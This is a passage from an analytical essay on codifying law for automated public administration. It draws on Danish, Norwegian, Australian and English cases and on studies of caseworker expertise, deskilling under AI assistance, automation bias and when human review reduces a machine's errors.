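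Denmark changed an air-pollution law so that its enforcement could be automated. Danish cities have zones that diesel lorries, buses and vans may enter only if they are new enough or have a particulate filter. When stricter requirements covering many more vehicles took effect in 2019, the industry wanted to drop the windscreen stickers that showed compliance. Cameras could read number plates and check them against the vehicle register, but the register did not show who had been driving. Parliament therefore made the owner responsible unless the driver accepted responsibility. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) describes the result as almost fully automated enforcement. The agency defended the change by arguing that police could otherwise have checked so many vehicles only at random and at great expense.

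The policy has affected other bills as well. Over two parliamentary sessions, a small secretariat commented on 218 of the 519 bills that went to parliament. More than half of the drafters who answered in the second session said they had amended their bill in response, up from about a quarter the year before. Ministries did much less about existing laws. Of the senior officials interviewed, 63% said their ministry had not systematically reviewed its laws, although the percentages suggest that only about eight officials were interviewed. These figures show how hard ministries tried to make laws suitable for software, but not how much casework they automated as a result.

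Justesen and Plesner (2018), in *From discretion to algorithms*, observed that officials justified automation by saying robots would take over routine work, but then had to remove discretion to create enough routine work for the robots. Managers also described people as slow, biased and prone to mistakes, yet employees had to make up for errors in automatic decisions and help citizens use the new self-service websites. An agency that leaves this labour out of c will overestimate its savings.

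*The Double Darkness of Digitalization* (Plesner and Justesen, 2022), a later study, drew on 19 interviews with public managers, lawyers, a software manager and a data scientist. It found that nobody took clear responsibility for the content of digital-ready laws. Ministry lawyers had little time and tended to regard digitalization as somebody else's job. Software developers wanted systems that ran smoothly and, according to a legal adviser who worked with them, would ask "Can't we just change the law a bit". A mathematician described weeks of going back and forth with a representative of the politicians over what a model could do. A developer who chooses a proxy (a recorded fact used in place of an unrecorded one) partly decides what the law means, as the designers of the Dutch student-grant system did.

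Plesner and Justesen's findings suggest that codification makes automation easier, and that people planning to automate ask for more codification. The researchers saw no sign that anyone was trying to bypass parliament, and their 19 interviews can't show how often technical staff shape a law.

### When objective rules are not simple

Denmark's early pension shows that codification can also make automation harder. In the 2019 election campaign, the Social Democrats promised that people who had worked for a very long time could retire up to three years early. The party wanted objective criteria so that the pension would be a right that did not depend on an official's assessment of someone's health. After the election, it agreed with two other parties to automate the pension's administration as far as possible.

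Nobody had kept a register from which a computer could count "years in the labour market", so the law relied mainly on contributions to a supplementary pension fund. For 1971 to 1977, half of a full year's contribution counts as a year of work. From 1978 an adult needs two thirds. Other rules cover apprentices, self-employed people, parents on leave and people who worked abroad, and the accompanying regulations add 64 more sections. Despite its great length, this is still a rule in Kaplow's terms.

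Both applicants and the agency had trouble working out what applicants were entitled to. In a ruling on five appeals, the national appeals board corrected the agency's interpretation in every case. For instance, the agency had used the wrong hourly rate to convert somebody's income in late 1977 into hours of work. As with the aged-care reviews, we can't tell from appeals how often the agency made mistakes, but the ruling shows that officials still needed judgment to decide whether old payslips, employers' statements and archive records made it probable that someone had held a claimed job.

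Røhl and colleagues blame both the complexity of people's working lives and the speed of the legislation. The government introduced its bill on the day public consultation closed. In terms of the cost model, politicians had expected objective criteria to reduce F, but F also includes working out what the criteria mean for everyone whose life doesn't fit the available records.

Norway's welfare agency did similar work when it automated a benefit for parents who stay at home with a sick child. Geirbo and Røste (2023), in *Talking About Algorithms*, interviewed five people involved, including developers and caseworkers. The team built a check for each legal requirement, such as whether the parent had applied in time and whether a doctor had provided information. The law often referred from one chapter to another. A human reader can follow these references easily, but they complicated the code.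 The team also found provisions that cancelled each other out, and it had to decide how to measure a 20% loss of income for a person who had no job.

Codification did some good here by exposing gaps that caseworkers had presumably been filling in different ways. It also depended on those caseworkers, because the agency released some of them from their normal duties to advise the developers and invited the rest to comment on how the system worked in practice. An agency that later loses such people may find the next version harder to specify.

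### Do language models still need rules?

The Danish and Norwegian studies mostly concern software that follows rules people wrote. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems hand-coded and distinguishes them from glass-box models, black-box models, general-purpose models and agents. Glass-box and black-box models both learn from data, but people can inspect how a glass-box model reaches its results. Language models are general-purpose systems, and agents take actions as well as producing text. Rystrøm and colleagues also reviewed widely cited research on public administration and found that 41% of the papers drew broader conclusions than the systems studied could support. Assuming that what holds for the Danish systems must hold for language models would be the same mistake.

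In 2003, Autor and colleagues called computers' need for explicit instructions a binding constraint "at present". By 2019, Young and colleagues could point to software that read handwritten cheques, a task that had been one of the standard examples of nonroutine work. Language models have since loosened the constraint much further.

An agency could now give a language model Ada's letter, the guidance on good reasons and several hundred past decisions with the officials' notes, and ask it to decide her case. Nobody would have to list the acceptable reasons first. F would fall without any codification, and an experienced official's judgment might be as easy to hand to a machine as a clerk's arithmetic. Australia's bill on disability budgets already anticipates something like this.

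Language models might reverse codification. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication about city government, suggests that agencies may have needed standardized processes only in an analog era, and that generative AI could free public servants to solve problems. On this view, an official with a good AI assistant could consider each person's circumstances for what it once cost to process a form.

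But agencies arguably still need what codification produces to build and test a language model. Like Australia's aged-care algorithm, the model can learn only from what staff recorded. If Ada's official had ticked a box for "forgetting", the model would learn nothing about electricity companies from that record. Targets also affect the examples. If managers have rewarded officials for closing cases quickly, many past decisions will be hasty, and a model that imitates them will look accurate when tested against them.

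This reply is right about records but gives less support to the claim about rules. A caseworker's free-form notes are a record, but writing them doesn't turn judgment into criteria somebody else can follow. An agency also doesn't have to test a model against its targets. In the invented agency, three experienced officials could each decide the same 500 cases afresh, phoning claimants when a file seemed to lack detail. At $40 a decision, this would cost $60,000. A sample of 500 is large enough to tell a 4% error rate from a 10% one, so the agency would have discovered that its saving was a loss.

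The test is weaker when experienced officials disagree. If they split on a tenth of the cases, nobody can say whether the model's error rate is 4% or 10%. A precise rule settles most such disagreements in advance. This is probably the main advantage codified work will keep, because an agency can test the software cheaply and defend its decisions in court. But the agency also risks counting a decision as correct because it follows the rule, even when the rule doesn't fit the person's circumstances.

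Language models can also help with codification. Young and colleagues listed turning unstructured text into structured data among the main uses of AI in government. A model could read Ada's letter and fill in the form, and ordinary software could then apply fixed rules to the answers. This would give an agency cheaper automation and more codified decisions.

### Agents in public agencies

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions with little supervision. It might look up a claimant's records, write to an employer and draft a decision. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that public-sector tasks tend to be well documented, consistently structured and repetitive, which makes them easier to automate. If so, codification helps even when nobody writes decision rules for the machine, because agents benefit from the documentation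 and regularity it produces.

An agency might use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, to find out how well an AI agent would do the work. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 1,304 papers on benchmarks for agents, using a language model whose judgments experts had validated. They looked for benchmarks that had realistic public-sector tasks, connected into processes as they are in an office, and that reported cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No benchmark met all their criteria, and the largest gaps were in relevance to the public sector and the range of results reported.

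Agents may still be very good at this work. But an agency can't take an agent's error rate e from a published score, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the errors fall mostly on one group of claimants. The agency would have to test the agent on its own cases, which adds to F.

Rystrøm and colleagues note that public servants spend only a small part of their time making decisions, and most of the rest on administration and coordination. An AI agent that does everything except make the decision still exercises discretion, because compiling evidence requires choosing what to include and how to present it. An agency could overlook this and believe it had left discretion with its staff. If the agent summarises Ada's phone call and leaves out the electricity company, the official who decides her case will see only that she forgot.

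## What experienced staff know, and how the knowledge is lost

If an AI agent leaves the electricity company out of its summary of Ada's case, an experienced official may suspect that something is missing and phone her. A newcomer is more likely to take the summary as complete. Automation can erode this safeguard only if experienced officials do notice such omissions and make better decisions as a result.

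### What caseworkers notice

In *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) asked Danish caseworkers which of their decisions an algorithm could take over. At a 2019 workshop, they presented an invented client, a 40-year-old with arthritis and early signs of depression who was looking for work. Requesting the client's medical records seemed the easiest decision to hand over. Nine caseworkers voted to let an algorithm decide, 14 wanted its advice, and none rejected it entirely.

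The decision to request medical records looked harder when the researchers interviewed job-centre caseworkers about real clients. One had recently met a client in a psychiatric hospital, shortly before the client was discharged. In such cases the doctors may still be working on a diagnosis, so the records may not yet explain why the person can't work. Other clients take a request for records as a sign of distrust, and asking too early can damage their relationship with the caseworker. A form can show when a caseworker requested the records, but probably not why they waited.

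Another client had used cannabis heavily for years. The law excused people with conditions such as depression from some job-search requirements, but cannabis abuse alone did not qualify. The caseworker expected that without an exemption the client would either never start treatment or miss her appointments at the job centre and lose money. The caseworker registered her as on sick leave until their next meeting and suggested that they see the rehabilitation counsellor together. Someone who later read only the entry "sick leave" would not learn about the cannabis use or the caseworker's reasons for the decision.

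In *Street-level bureaucrats as policymakers in the implementation of information system* (Rossi, Tuurnas and Stenvall, 2024), social workers in the Finnish city of Vantaa described similar gaps. Their new software offered "yes" or "no" for substance abuse. One worker had a client who had injected drugs but had been clean for a year. Ticking "no" left no space to explain this, so the worker had to write it somewhere else. Another worker refused to type during meetings because she needed to watch the client's face and gestures.

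Colleagues hold some of this knowledge as a group. Danish caseworkers left notes for each other, for example that a client easily became aggressive, and asked for advice when they were stuck. One caseworker worried that colleagues would have less reason to talk if software gave the advice. If they talked less, the office could lose this shared knowledge even if each caseworker remembered what they knew.

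Flügge and colleagues concluded that even caseworkers can oversimplify their work when they discuss it in the abstract. This fits Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge. A simpler explanation is that only nine or ten of the workshop's participants had worked in job centres, while all the interviewees had. Either way, an agency that asks its staff in a meeting which tasks are simple may get the wrong answer.

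These studies show what caseworkers pay attention to, but not whether the caseworkers were right. The woman with the cannabis problem might have started treatment even without the exemption.

### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions are often wrong. Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often right. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to find out where they disagreed and discovered that they mostly didn't. They concluded that people develop trustworthy intuitions under two conditions:

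- The environment is regular enough, meaning that there are cues that reliably indicate what is going on or what will happen next.
- People have the opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

Confidence is not a reliable sign that a judgment is accurate. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

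Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and worked out which signs they had used, including some missing from the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. One of the researchers and a colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and created a training programme for new nurses. In this case, codification spread tacit knowledge that might otherwise have been lost when the nurses retired.

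A person can also be an expert in one part of a job and not in another, which Kahneman and Klein called "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for instance, may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud badly. Caseworkers' expertise is probably uneven too. The table applies the two conditions to four tasks in public services. The entries are rough judgments, since nobody has measured most of them.

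| Task | Are there reliable cues? | Does the official find out whether they were right? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a client has not understood a question | Usually | Within minutes |
| Spotting an implausible income on a form | Often | Only if someone checks |
| Judging whether a work placement is too demanding | Sometimes | Within weeks, but placements fail for many reasons |
| Predicting whether a child will come to harm | Weak ones | Late or never, and stepping in changes the outcome |

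Officials who decide on benefits get particularly lopsided feedback. An official who wrongly rejects Ada's excuse will learn of the mistake only if she appeals, and one who accepts a false excuse may never find out. After twenty years, such an official could still be no better at these decisions than a beginner. Agencies could partly fix this by telling officials what happened to their cases.

Child protection may be worse, because the feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who seemed unusually good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, a social worker who thinks a family is dangerous may watch it more closely, find more to investigate and conclude that she was right.

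Kahneman and Klein thought statistical formulas usually do better than people where cues are weak, mainly because a formula treats the same facts the same way every time. An agency that replaces an official's hunches about the distant future with such a formula may therefore lose little. The skills most worth protecting are probably those that staff use in interviews, such as getting a frightened person to talk or noticing that a story doesn't match the file. Kahneman and Klein also considered recognising an unusual case a mark of real expertise. Someone overseeing software needs this ability most, because its designers are least likely to have provided for unusual cases.

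### Decay, missed learning and departure

An office can lose skill because experienced staff stop practising, because newcomers never learn, or because experts leave and the agency doesn't replace them. Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic account of the first two causes in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing on factories and aircraft. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong.

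An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a beginner when it fails. Knowledge fades too, since people recall most easily what they use often. The operator also has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which demands more skill than running it normally.

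Newcomers may never acquire this knowledge. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching without practice doesn't stick. Many of the people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand. She wrote that the automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

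This implies a delay between automation and the loss of effective oversight, which could mislead a government. Suppose an agency automates its decisions and tests for two years whether its staff can catch the software's errors. The staff may do well because they learned the work before the software arrived. The agency concludes that human oversight works, but it starts to lose the ability to catch errors when those people retire fifteen years later.

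Bainbridge also argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. When Danish politicians agreed on digital-ready laws, they hoped software would instead give specialists more time for complicated cases. Both could happen, because a specialist with years of practice may benefit from the extra time, while a newcomer who has never handled ordinary incomes has no basis for noticing an unusual one.

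*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper based on argument and a few earlier studies, mostly of industrial plants. A plant operator sees the effect of a mistake within minutes or hours, but a caseworker may never see it. Bainbridge's account therefore fits best where caseworkers had good feedback before automation, since those who had none had less skill to lose.

Agencies also lose knowledge when experts leave. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) describes how Indiana stopped having career caseworkers interview applicants and used online forms and a call centre instead. The new call-centre employees lacked the experience to handle complicated calls, and denials of applications rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left.

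Here automation helped to drive experts out, but often the experts leave first and automation follows. About 150,000 American state and local employees retired early at the start of the pandemic. In November 2023, state and local governments had twice as many openings as hires, partly because private employers had raised pay faster. Shorey quotes the head of Idaho's human resources division as saying that the state would have to look to technology for many jobs. In such places, an office with a lot of software and little expertise may have lost the expertise before it adopted the software.

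A hypothetical office with 20 caseworkers and equal workloads shows why these losses are hard to tell apart. Fifteen experienced caseworkers catch 80% of the software's errors in their cases and five new ones catch 40%, so the office catches 70% overall.

| What happens | Errors the office catches |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 70% |
| Lack of practice lowers the experienced caseworkers' rate to 70% | 62.5% |
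| Five experienced caseworkers leave and beginners replace them | 60% |
| Newcomers stop learning and the last experienced caseworker retires | 40% |

An auditor who saw the rate fall from 70% to about 60% wouldn't know whether the staff needed more practice or better pay. To find out, the auditor would have to follow the same people over time.

### Decision tools in Queensland

Some agencies codified judgment long before they had software that could exercise it, so their experience is a test of what codification does by itself. The best-known case in child protection is Queensland, Australia. After public inquiries criticised its services, the state introduced Structured Decision Making, a set of forms from the Children's Research Center in Wisconsin. *Why are changes made in child protection* (2014), a commentary on research by the social work scholar Philip Gillingham, attributes the decision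 more to ideology than to evidence.

In 2007, Gillingham observed how child protection workers in Queensland used four of the tools. Gillingham and Humphreys (2010), in *Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools*, reported that staff did not use the tools as the designers intended, and that the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise. One tool scored a family's risk, and Gillingham found in *Practitioner perspectives on the family risk evaluation tool* (2009) that workers did not use it to make decisions and regarded it as "just another form to fill in".

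The tools may have weakened workers' judgment by changing what managers did, even though workers ignored the tools when they made decisions. In *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (2011), Gillingham stressed the importance of how an organisation regards its tools in relation to its staff's expertise. Gillingham also wrote in *Social work and child protection* that the department thought in-house training and tools would be enough for people without a social work qualification. A manager who believes this has less reason to hire experts or train beginners properly, even if nobody reads the forms.

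But Queensland's tools are weak evidence that codification destroys skill. The state had used them across its services only since 2006, a year before Gillingham's fieldwork. Experienced workers had hardly any time to forget what they knew, and no newcomer could have become an expert in that time under any system. Most of the workers he met were not qualified social workers, but Australian states had hired people without that qualification long before the tools arrived. He saw practice that "amounted to gross incompetence" in Queensland, but he had also seen it in Victoria, where he worked in the 1990s. Gillingham was also more cautious in his 2011 paper than he and Humphreys had been the year before, writing that decision tools "may impair" professional development.

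For *Decision Making in Child and Family Welfare*, however, Gillingham, Harnett and colleagues (2017) interviewed 30 practitioners at three non-government agencies in Queensland. The practitioners used a range of tools and frameworks and found them supportive. Their agencies did different work from the state's investigators, and a worker may find a tool supportive without getting better at the job. Still, it is hard to blame forms as such when Gillingham got such different answers in the same state.

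A later study tested the decisions themselves. Jenkins and Tilbury (2024), in *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment*, followed 17,851 children whom Queensland investigated in 2018 and checked whether the department investigated them again within 12 months. The risk tool made many mistakes, of different kinds for different groups:

| | Indigenous children | Other children |
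|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rated as high risk, among those not investigated again | 48.9% | 31.7% |
| Wrongly rated as lower risk, among those investigated again | 39% | 59% |

Workers could depart from the tool's recommendation and had instructions to consider Indigenous families' history and culture. Jenkins and Tilbury found that this discretion did not reduce the unfairness.

We would expect that result if twelve years of scoring had eroded the workers' expertise, but also if they had never had much expertise or if nobody can predict a new investigation well. Jenkins and Tilbury acknowledge that their measure is flawed, because a new investigation is not the same as harm to a child and depends partly on whom the department chooses to watch.

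Branco reported in *Queensland Child Safety Department Ditches 'Racially Biased' Screening Tool* that Queensland has since stopped using the risk tool. Queensland Child Safety's policy *Structured Decision Making* (2025), in effect since that April, keeps the forms for assessing a child's immediate safety and the strengths and needs of children and parents. Queensland could provide better evidence than it has so far if someone measured staff judgment before and after the change.

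### England's attempt to reverse course

England went further than Queensland with the linked forms and deadlines of its Integrated Children's System, which it later tried to loosen. *When Policy O'erleaps Itself* (2010), by Sue White and colleagues, reports that social workers said they spent well over half their time at the computer. That leaves less time with families, and so less of the practice and feedback through which social workers learn to understand them.

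Expertise was central to Eileen Munro's review for the government, *A Child-Centred System* (2011). Munro thought that managers and inspectors had come to check whether staff followed procedures, and too seldom checked whether children were better off. She recommended that the government remove prescribed deadlines, national assessment forms and national requirements for IT systems. She was also concerned that good social workers were being promoted and no longer saw families, a loss that staffing figures can miss. She therefore recommended that each council have a principal social worker, a senior manager who still did frontline work.

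Prescription was probably not the main cause of weak expertise, because the weakness seems to have persisted after the government relaxed the rules. In 2013 it abolished the separate initial assessment, though it set a limit of 45 working days for the whole assessment. Years later, Community Care's *What would most improve child protection in England?* reported that a national review still called for "sharper specialist child protection skills and expertise", especially in complex risk assessment.

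England never really tried what Munro proposed, so this doesn't refute her. She said in Community Care's *Eileen Munro on the legacy of her child protection review* that her reforms had not been realised, largely because they coincided with public spending cuts. She had also underestimated how "paralysing" councils could find it to move away from compliance while expecting an inspection.

Forms may have been a symptom of defensive practice as much as a cause of it. In an ethnography of English social workers in 2014, Andrew Whittaker found that heavy demand and a culture of accountability led them to take shortcuts and to protect themselves from blame in advance. A frightened social worker with 30 cases will probably write defensive notes whether or not the government prescribes the form. Removing some rules in England was not enough to restore expertise, but we can't tell how much of that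 was due to the remaining rules and how much to caseloads, funding and fear.

### What AI assistance does to skill

The best measurements of deskilling come from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors performed without AI after they had been exposed to it.

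Four Polish centres began using AI in some of their colonoscopies at the end of 2021. Researchers compared the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

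Other explanations are more plausible. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including 734 with AI. The doctors may have hurried because they were busier, or the extra patients may have been healthier. Doctors using AI found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which is also lower than the rate before the centres had AI. Something besides the loss of unaided skill had probably changed, unless the AI was making doctors worse even while they used it.

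Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done 2,000 examinations to forget what an adenoma looks like. If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their knowledge but lost the habit of looking carefully. That habit might return quickly with practice. But a caseworker who knows what a suspicious file looks like will still miss the error if they have stopped looking.

Randomised trials have tested how using AI affects newcomers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, that group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions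 about finding errors in code, a skill close to the one that oversight requires.

Programmers who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who let it write the code. But they had chosen how to use it, so they may have been keener to learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested the effect of an assistant's design more directly in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). They randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring version that offered hints and withheld answers, or no AI.

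| | Practice, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | About the same |

Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did better while they had it, but their scores fell once it was taken away. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have missed this, and a manager who judged new caseworkers by their output with AI could make the same mistake. The tutoring version largely avoided the harm, so assistance doesn't have to prevent learning. But an agency that wants cases closed quickly has little reason to buy software that withholds the answer.

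AI might help caseworkers learn by giving them feedback they currently lack. One caseworker at the Danish workshop wanted to tell clients that a recommendation was based on what had helped most people in their situation, not on three cases she remembered. A system that showed her how earlier placements had turned out could improve her intuitions, if she made her own judgment before seeing the results.

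All this evidence about AI comes from studies of doctors, programmers and schoolchildren. No comparable study seems to have measured public caseworkers' unaided judgment before and after they began using AI. The evidence about caseworkers is mostly testimony. Another caseworker at the workshop compared AI to satellite navigation, saying that people who rely on it get lost in Copenhagen without it, and feared that "we will lose some of our professionalism". The caseworker was making a prediction about a tool they had been asked to imagine.

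The loss of knowledge would be harder to measure in a job centre than in a clinic, where a laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma. To score a caseworker's decision about sick leave, researchers would first need to find experienced caseworkers who agreed on the right decision, and to do so before those caseworkers retired.

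## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Experienced caseworkers can miss a machine's mistakes and can also overturn its correct decisions. Human review improves decisions only if reviewers fix more errors than they introduce, which depends partly on how often the machine is wrong.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an interview, and gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer then checks every decision. She rejects a share h of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones, and each rejection reverses the decision. The final error rate consists of the machine's errors that she missed plus the new errors that she introduced:

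e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Without her it would have been e, so review helps only when:

h/f > (1 − e)/e

If the machine is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases, it makes 500 errors and 9,500 right decisions. A reviewer who rejects 2% of the right decisions introduces 190 new errors. If she also catches 60% of the machine's errors, 200 remain, and the final error rate falls to 3.9%. If she catches only 30%, 350 remain, and the rate rises to 5.4%. Her review lowers the error rate only if she catches more than 38%. If an office's catch rate fell from 70% to 40% as its experienced caseworkers retired, its final error rate would rise from 3.4% to 4.9%, barely better than the 5% it would have without review.

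The more accurate the machine is, the better a reviewer has to be to improve on it, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions that the reviewer could wrongly reject. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the reviewer still rejects 2% of correct decisions.

| Machine's error rate | Share of errors she must catch to break even | Final error rate if she catches 60% |
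|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 38% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| 1% | Impossible | 2.4% |

If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, this reviewer would roughly double the error rate even if she caught every mistake, because she would also reject some correct decisions. To help, she would have to reject fewer of them, perhaps by asking a colleague to confirm each change.

The agency could also show her only the decisions most likely to be wrong. If 30% of those are wrong, she needs to catch only about 5% of the errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar arrangement for SNAP, the American food benefit. A caseworker decides first, a language model compares the decision with the documents and the state's written policy, and a person checks whatever the model flags. The researchers assumed that each flag takes five minutes to check and that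 checkers correct 80% of the real errors they look at. An agency that adopted the design would have to find out whether its own staff perform as well.

The formula counts every error equally, although wrongly stopping a payment may do far more harm than wrongly continuing one. A reviewer who only turns refusals into approvals could therefore do good while raising the error rate. The formula also overstates reviewers' performance when there are more than two possible answers. In Australian aged care, which has eight levels, a reviewer who rightly rejects level 3 may still replace it with another wrong level.

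### Do officials defer to the machine?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong, would make h low. Psychologists found it in aviation and health care, where people had long worked with reliable automatic systems. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) looked for it in government with three experiments in the Netherlands.

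Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe. Half learned that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that human consultants had. In two of the experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one.

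| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score | Followed it against a Dutch name | Followed it against a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | | |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

The columns about names include only participants of Dutch descent. In the two experiments with citizens, people followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. Civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, with odds about half as high (odds ratio 0.54, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.83).

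Citizens were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means following advice when it matches a stereotype. The evidence is thin. The odds ratio was 1.50, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 2.40, and the result was statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Civil servants showed the reverse pattern. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority had used nationality to select parents for fraud checks. A third of them mentioned that case when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. They may have become more alert to discrimination, or they may have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey from a panel with government links.

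These experiments measured whether people defer more to a machine than to a human expert, which is a narrower question than whether they catch a machine's errors. Nearly nine in ten participants overrode the score, though the researchers had told them it was 95% accurate. The teachers were invented and had no future performance to check the score against, so we can't tell whether the participants who overrode it were right to.

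*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) ran into the same difficulty with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and decided where to wait for the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system recommended a location. Earlier interviews had established which location most officers would choose anyway. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, most would wait near the motorway, because those robbers usually escape in fast cars.

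Across 294 responses, officers trusted a recommendation more when it matched their professional judgment, and they were more likely to follow it the more they trusted it. Selten and his colleagues concluded that officers trust AI that confirms what they already think. But the difference was modest, with average trust on a seven-point scale at about 5.3 for matching recommendations and 4.9 for the others, so officers were still fairly trusting of advice they disagreed with.

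If reviewers mostly catch the errors that surprise them, they will be least useful for checking a model trained on their own past decisions. Suppose officials have long disbelieved young men who say they overslept because of medication. A model trained on those decisions will reject the same explanation from young men, and the officials who review its output will see nothing odd.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used questions with known answers, so the researchers could measure both kinds of mistake. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 had no help. The other 94 saw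 a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were right.

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Caseworkers who got the best suggestions would have scored at least 96% by accepting all of them. They scored 76%, so they must have rejected between 20% and 24% of the correct suggestions. In the yes-or-no formula, a reviewer who rejects 20% of correct suggestions (f = 20%) can't improve on a machine that is right more than five times in six, even if she catches every error.

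The same caseworkers also trusted the machine's suggestions too much. On the questions the control group found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Many of the caseworkers who saw it could presumably have answered correctly on their own, so knowing the subject did not protect them.

The caseworkers had to answer from memory, whereas a real reviewer can open the policy manual. They also advise on many programmes and don't decide applications. More than a third of them failed an attention check, but Gosciak and her colleagues kept them in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted at work too. The companion report *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot with a working chatbot, in which use tended to decline over time.

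The Dutch participants overrode readily, while the American caseworkers gave up answers they could have got right. The experiments differ in many ways, but the main reason is probably that the Dutch participants had the contrary evidence next to the score, in the same table, while the caseworkers in Los Angeles had to supply it from their own knowledge. Officials who review a benefit decision are usually in the caseworkers' position, as they would be with a file that left out Ada's electricity company.

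Training may help people reject a machine's wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed wrong advice from a decision aid in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and training did not seem to make the cadets more willing to accept correct advice.

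Outside experiments, staff mostly report using their own judgment. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed frontline workers and found that most combined the tool's output with their own views, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. People may not notice when they defer, so interviews could understate how often they do. But Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and also found that caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to match a score.

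Deference may still grow. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect officials who work with a reliable system for years to become less sceptical of it, as pilots did. A survey in which respondents make one decision about a fictional algorithm can't detect this.

### What a reviewer needs besides skill

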